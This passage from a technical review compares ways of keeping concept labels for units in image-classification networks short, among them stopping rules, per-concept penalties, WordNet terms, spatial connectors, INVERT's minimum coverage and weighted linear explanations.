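Makinwa and colleagues used detection accuracy to choose among the formulas that beam search had kept. This gave 438 of the 512 units in ResNet-18 a single concept, and the scores of these labels were less closely related to the network's accuracy than before. They then went back to choosing formulas by IoU, but stopped the search once adding another concept no longer improved detection accuracy. This gave 245 units a single concept. They inspected these labels and judged that the single concept summed up the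 longer formula in 179 cases. For the other 66 units, the longer formulas had not raised detection accuracy.

To test the stopping rule, Makinwa and colleagues took the images in which a unit was active and its label was present, and measured how often the network classified them correctly. Across units, the correlation between this share and detection accuracy was 0.53 under the stopping rule and 0.49 when the labels were formulas of three concepts. This small improvement concerns the network's predictions, and they did not have people use the labels.

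A more serious problem is that detection accuracy doesn't measure what the unit does outside the label. If unit 106 were active on the bullring in 90% of bullring photographs and on the court in 80% of tennis photographs, adding tennis courts to the label would lower the score. The search would stop at "bullring", which leaves out most of the sports grounds. Makinwa and colleagues suggest that future versions of the search could continue after a small drop in the score.

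### A price for each concept

Another option is to subtract a penalty λ for each of a label's n concepts:

penalised score = IoU − λ × n

For unit 106, Mu and Andreas's labels with one, three and ten concepts have IoUs of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.17. Going from one concept to three gains 0.035 per concept, and going from three to ten gains about 0.007. Three concepts therefore win for any penalty between those two values. The same calculation for three other units, assuming their longest formulas also have ten concepts, gives different ranges:

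| Unit | IoU with 1, 3 and 10 concepts | Penalties for which 3 concepts win |
|---|---|---|
| 106 | 0.05, 0.12, 0.17 | 0.007 to 0.035 |
| 16 | 0.031, 0.064, 0.112 | 0.007 to 0.017 |
| 0 | 0.075, 0.106, 0.107 | 0.0001 to 0.016 |
| 24 | 0.053, 0.058, 0.060 | 0.0003 to 0.0025 |

These penalties are an illustration, and nobody has proposed them for these units. They do show an advantage over a fixed length, which is that the number of concepts can vary by unit. With a penalty of 0.005, unit 24 would get one concept, unit 0 would get three, and units 16 and 106 would get ten each. Ten concepts would suit unit 16, which Mu and Andreas judged polysemantic.

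But the IoU doesn't determine the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 0.01 instead of 0.005, units 16 and 106 would drop from ten concepts to three. The result also depends on which lengths are available. Makinwa and colleagues report an intermediate score of 0.157 for unit 106. That formula probably has five concepts, in which case five is the best length for penalties between about 0.002 and 0.018, and three is best only above that. Justifying a penalty would require experiments that measure how much each extra concept slows readers down and adds to their mistakes.

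Minimum description length, a principle from information theory, does supply a price. It favours the label for which the label itself and a list of corrections to its predictions take the fewest bits to write down. Naming one of 1,105 concepts and one of three connectors takes log₂(3,315), or about 12 bits. Suppose an OR term adds 500 locations and the unit is active at 40 of them:

1. Without the term, a reader would expect activity at about 0.5% of these locations. Recording where the unit is really active takes about 309 bits.
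2. With the term, the reader would expect activity at about 10% of them, and the record takes about 203 bits.
3. The term saves 106 bits and costs 12, so it stays in the label.

The term saves almost nine times as many bits as it takes to name the concept, although most of the locations it adds are misses. With twice as many photographs, the saving would double, while the number of bits needed to name the concept would stay the same. The calculation treats locations as independent, which exaggerates the saving, but on a large probing dataset the principle would probably still allow very long formulas. The number of bits also has little to do with how easy a term is to read, since "dinette" takes exactly as many bits as "chair".

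### Words that cover more

One general term can sometimes replace a list of specific ones, which shortens the label without losing coverage. *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Massidda and Bacciu) assigns WordNet concepts to units and combinations of units. WordNet is a network of English words linked by meaning. It places "cat" under "animal", so every location marked "cat" also counts as "animal". "Animal" then has the same mask as a long list of animals joined by OR, but a length of one.

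If the search had a general concept for sports grounds, it could label unit 106 "sports field AND NOT football field", which uses two concepts instead of ten. The IoU might not stay near 0.17, because the general concept also covers grounds that the ten-concept list leaves out. If the unit doesn't activate on golf courses, for instance, including them would add false positives.

An ontology may not help very often, though. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin labelled the same units once with human marks and once with a model's marks. They then looked for WordNet terms that would unite the concepts on which the two labels differed, but found them for only 4% of all concepts. They could not unite even "cushion" and "pillow" this way. Another 8% were pairs such as "traffic light" and "road", which appear in the same images more than 75% of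 the time but are different kinds of thing. The study compared concepts between two labels, so the share that WordNet can unite could be higher among the items of a single list.

General terms can also be obscure. WordNet's term for the group that includes rabbits is "leporid", and *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* mentions that even the model that simulated activations had trouble with it. A reader might prefer "rabbit OR hare". Confalonieri, Moscoso del Prado and colleagues (2019) remark in *An Ontology-based Approach to Explaining Artificial Neural Networks* that few methods address how to use domain knowledge and how it affects whether people understand an explanation.

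Sometimes the dataset lacks the right word. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the INVERT labelling method, describes a unit in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. INVERT labelled the unit "African chameleon". Networks trained on ImageNet are known to pick up on Chinese watermarks, so the researchers added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones. The label changed to "Chinese text", with an almost perfect score of 0.99. The new label is as short as the old one and far more informative, but the researchers had to suspect watermarks before they knew which images to add.

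La Rosa and Gilpin make a routine of adding missing concepts. A user dissatisfied with a label looks at the active regions it doesn't explain, adds a concept that seems to fit, and runs the search again. A segmentation model marks the new concept in every image, so nobody has to annotate the images by hand. One unit in their scene network had the label "trade name, brand name, brand, marque", apparently four synonyms for a single concept, with an IoU of 0.093. The researchers thought the unit seemed to respond to shops or shop windows, which ADE20k doesn't annotate. When they added these concepts, the search used them and the IoU rose.

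The user corrects the list of concepts, not the label, and the search discards any suggestion that fits the unit worse than the existing concepts. This guards well against wishful labels, but it has two gaps. First, the segmentation model gives each pixel the most likely concept from a list, so a new entry can take pixels away from old ones and change their scores. Second, the user chooses the new concept after looking at the same images the search uses for scoring. Testing on a fresh set of images would show how much of the gain is real.

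A larger vocabulary doesn't guarantee more accurate labels. Linear Explanations compared vocabularies on ResNet-50 and found an average correlation of 0.338 between predicted and actual activations with 1,000 class names. The correlation rose to 0.377 with 8,438 concepts, made up of class names, Broden's labels and common nouns, but was only 0.356 with the 20,000 most common English words. The paper suggests this may be because the list of common words is noisier and lacks some precise class names.

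### Connectors for position

Harth added connectors to AND, OR and AND NOT because he saw units that seemed to respond to two things appearing together, and units that were active just outside an object. AND is of little use for the first kind. A pixel in Broden can have only one object mark, so "chair AND table" covers almost nothing. The new connectors work on the 7 by 7 grid of cells:

- **A WITH B** covers the cells of A in every image that contains B anywhere.
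- **A CLOSE TO B** covers the cells of A that have a cell of B nearby, within a 5 by 5 square without its corners.
- **A CLOSE B** joins "A CLOSE TO B" and "B CLOSE TO A" with OR.
- **EXPAND(A)**, written A-X, covers the cells of A and any cell with at least three neighbours in A, counting diagonal ones.

EXPAND enlarges an object that fills a three-by-three block from 9 cells to 13, but it doesn't enlarge an object that covers only one or two cells.

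Harth compared formulas with and without these new connectors at lengths of three and ten, and the formulas with them scored higher on both IoU and ImRoU. Some improvement was to be expected, because adding connectors, like raising the length limit, cannot lower the best available score.

The connectors also reduced the share of scene concepts in three-concept formulas, from 58% to 42% with IoU and from 14% to 8% with ImRoU. Harth suggests that a search needs scene concepts less when it can find a better fit.

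However, the comparison at equal length favors the new connectors because EXPAND does not count towards length. Each concept can appear plain or expanded, so a three-concept formula has eight versions, all of length three. "A CLOSE B" also counts as two concepts, although writing it out with CLOSE TO mentions each concept twice.

Whether this matters to a reader depends on the connector. Someone who overlooks the X in "chair-X" misses only a narrow margin around the chair, so EXPAND probably adds little difficulty. If the coarse grid makes most units active slightly beyond their object, a single remark could cover all of their labels. CLOSE requires more thought because the reader has to imagine where two objects are relative to each other. Length would be a fairer measure of difficulty if it counted every connector the reader has to interpret. Harth did not test how easily people read his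 connectors.

### A minimum breadth

INVERT instead handles length through its scoring metric, AUC, which is the probability that a random image with the label activates the unit more than a random image without it. Joining two small classes with OR gives a label whose AUC is roughly the average of theirs. If A and B are small classes of equal size with AUCs of 0.99 and 0.97, "A OR B" has an AUC of about 0.98, so the search would select A alone.

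Bykov and colleagues labelled 50 random units in each of four networks. Without restrictions on the labels, the best one was usually a single class. They regard such labels as precise but narrow, so they require each label to cover a minimum share of the images. They call the result a trade-off between simplicity and precision. Longer formulas have a higher AUC at a given minimum share, but raising that share lowers the AUC.

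Bykov and colleagues used 50,000 images, 50 for each class, so a label that must cover at least 0.2% of the images has to include at least two classes, and one that must cover 1% has to include at least ten. Their longest formulas have five concepts, and five classes joined with OR cover only 0.5% of the images. To reach 1%, the search has to use general terms, and they had added 473 of these from WordNet. The minimum therefore pushes the search towards words such as "dog" rather than lists of breeds.

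The same requirement makes labels less accurate for a unit that responds to only one class, because a label that must cover 500 images would be wrong about at least 450 of them. Choosing the minimum share is therefore no less arbitrary than choosing a penalty per concept, though it is easier to explain.

INVERT can also improve a label without making it longer. Bykov and colleagues tested it on the output units of three image classifiers, where the correct class is known. INVERT's labels matched the correct class for 73% to 87% of the units, versus 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. Network Dissection was at a disadvantage because it needs object outlines, and the researchers could only give it rectangular boxes.

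### Weighted lists

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, by Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng, replaces the formula with a weighted sum. Part of the label for one unit in ResNet-50 is 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The unit's predicted activation on an image is the sum of each weight times the probability that its concept is present. The prediction is a number, so activations don't have to be converted to yes or no.

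The search for a label has four steps:

1. For every image and concept, record whether the concept is present. The information comes from existing class labels or from SigLIP's estimates.
2. Fit weights that predict the unit's activations on 70% of the images, with a penalty that keeps most weights at or near zero.
3. Build the label one concept at a time from those with the highest weights. Add a concept only if it raises the correlation on another 10% of the images by more than 0.02, and stop at ten.
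4. Score the label on the remaining 20%.

The threshold of 0.02 works much like a penalty per concept, and a user can raise it to get shorter labels. These are the results for five networks, next to those of CLIP-Dissect, which gives each unit one concept:

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Class labels (average length) | SigLIP (average length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.187 | 0.292 (4.4) | 0.377 (4.7) |
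| ResNet-18 | 0.221 | 0.339 (4.7) | 0.437 (4.3) |
| VGG-16 | 0.230 | 0.433 (7.6) | 0.497 (6.1) |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.172 | 0.324 (2.0) | 0.349 (1.8) |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.055 | 0.188 (1.5) | 0.218 (1.5) |

On the two ViT networks, explanations that average fewer than two concepts score at least twice as high as CLIP-Dissect's. Part of SigLIP's advantage comes from the scoring, which used a related model to simulate activations. When Oikarinen and Weng used an older CLIP model instead, the score for ResNet-50 fell from 0.377 to 0.296, still the highest of the methods they compared.

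Adapting the length of the description to each unit made little difference to the average correlation. With class labels, giving every unit in ResNet-50 four concepts scored 0.296, slightly better than the 0.292 for adaptive descriptions, which averaged 4.4 concepts. With SigLIP, five concepts per unit did as well as adaptive descriptions averaging 4.7. Oikarinen and Weng still prefer to adapt the length, so that simple units get simple descriptions.

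A short label can also belong to a unit that is hard to interpret. Oikarinen and Weng think many ViT units are either clearly about one thing or very hard to interpret, and the search stops early in both cases. A reader who sees one concept can't tell whether it describes the unit well or whether the search found no other concept that helped. Printing the correlation beside the label would solve this.

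Oikarinen and Weng describe their labels as easy to comprehend and much less complex than clustered formulas with 15 concepts. They argue for this but don't test it on readers. Their argument is somewhat convincing, because a weighted list has no brackets and its order doesn't matter, so a reader can skip the numbers and still learn which concepts count most. Omitting the smallest term usually changes the prediction only a little, while omitting the last concept of a nested formula can reverse the answer.

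But weights are awkward for combinations. If a unit responds only to white tables, the label "table AND white" describes it exactly, while a weighted sum such as 1 × table + 1 × white wrongly predicts some activity for a white wall or a brown table. Weights are also harder to read when concepts overlap. Most dogs are pets, so the label 2 × dog + 1 × pet usually predicts 3 for a dog, but a reader who looks only at the first weight would expect 2.

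The closest evidence from people comes from an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who gave participants weighted lists of concepts, but the interface added up the weights for them. A direct comparison would give people a formula and a weighted list for the same unit, with the same number of concepts in each, and test which leads to better predictions. Testing lists without the weights would also be useful. If people predicted just as well with those, the weights could be used in the computation without being shown.

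### Describing something other than a unit

If a unit responds to several unrelated things, its label can't be both short and complete. It may be better to describe something other than individual units. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) propose using principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. In a user study with AlexNet, they found the most important components significantly more interpretable than the most important neurons. Relatively few components also account for much of the variation in the activations, so there is less to describe.

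This is some of the most direct human evidence for any of the remedies, although it concerns a single, old network. Randomly mixing AlexNet's units reduces the number of distinct concepts they match by 80%, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) adds that the match gets steadily worse as the mixing gets stronger. This does not necessarily contradict the evidence for principal components, which are not random mixtures because they depend on how the activations vary. The two results also rest on different measures, human judgement for principal components and overlap with Broden's concepts for random mixing.

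Even within one network, accuracy depends heavily on which elements are being explained. The last block of ViT-B/16 contains ordinary units and a residual stream, a set of values that each block adds to and passes on. Linear Explanations with SigLIP reached an average correlation of 0.349 for the ordinary units and 0.146 for the elements of the residual stream. Oikarinen and Weng attribute the gap to the fact that single elements of the residual stream have no special role compared with any other direction. Using more concepts would probably not have closed the gap.

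Oikarinen and Weng also suggest applying their method to features from sparse autoencoders. A feature with a single meaning should be easy to label briefly, though Puri and colleagues' clarity scores for language models give reason to doubt this. A layer also has far more features than neurons, so describing all of it may take more reading even if each label is shorter.

A single word can be enough to describe a combination of a few units. Bykov and colleagues picked the units that best detected "boat", "house" and "lakeside", put their activations on a common scale, and took the lowest of the three for each image. The combination detected boathouses in another dataset better than any of the three units did alone. They built a handful of such combinations by hand, starting from the word they wanted, so the example doesn't show how to start from an arbitrary unit and find a combination that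 one word describes.

### A short summary first

An explanation can also show a short summary first and the full formula on request. For unit 106, a reader would first see "sports fields, except football fields". One click could show the three-concept label with its IoU, and a second could show the ten-concept label and the images that activate the unit most. A reader skimming 512 units would mostly read the summaries. Someone who suspects a fault could use the longer labels and images to check whether the summary leaves anything out.

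Makinwa and colleagues' stopping rule could supply the first-layer summary for the 179 units where they judged that a single concept summed up the longer formula. For other units, the best single concept can mislead, as "river" does for unit 22, so a person or a language model would have to write the summary from the full formula and the images. If an open-vocabulary model marked where the summary applies, researchers could compute the summary's IoU as well as the formula's, and readers could see how much accuracy is lost in the shorter version.

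The layers can also differ in the concepts they draw on. La Rosa and Gilpin show three labels for one unit in their bird network. The first draws on all the concepts, the second only on species, colours and shapes, and the third only on body parts. The first label scores highest, but the other two contain concepts that did not fit in it.

The experiments closest to layered labels had mixed results. In the small study of property recommendations, which was about training data, opening the details step by step worked best. In the experiments of Lage and colleagues, short names with separate definitions slowed people down, but those participants needed the definition to answer the question. Layers may therefore save time for readers who can often stop at the summary and slow down readers who need the full formula.
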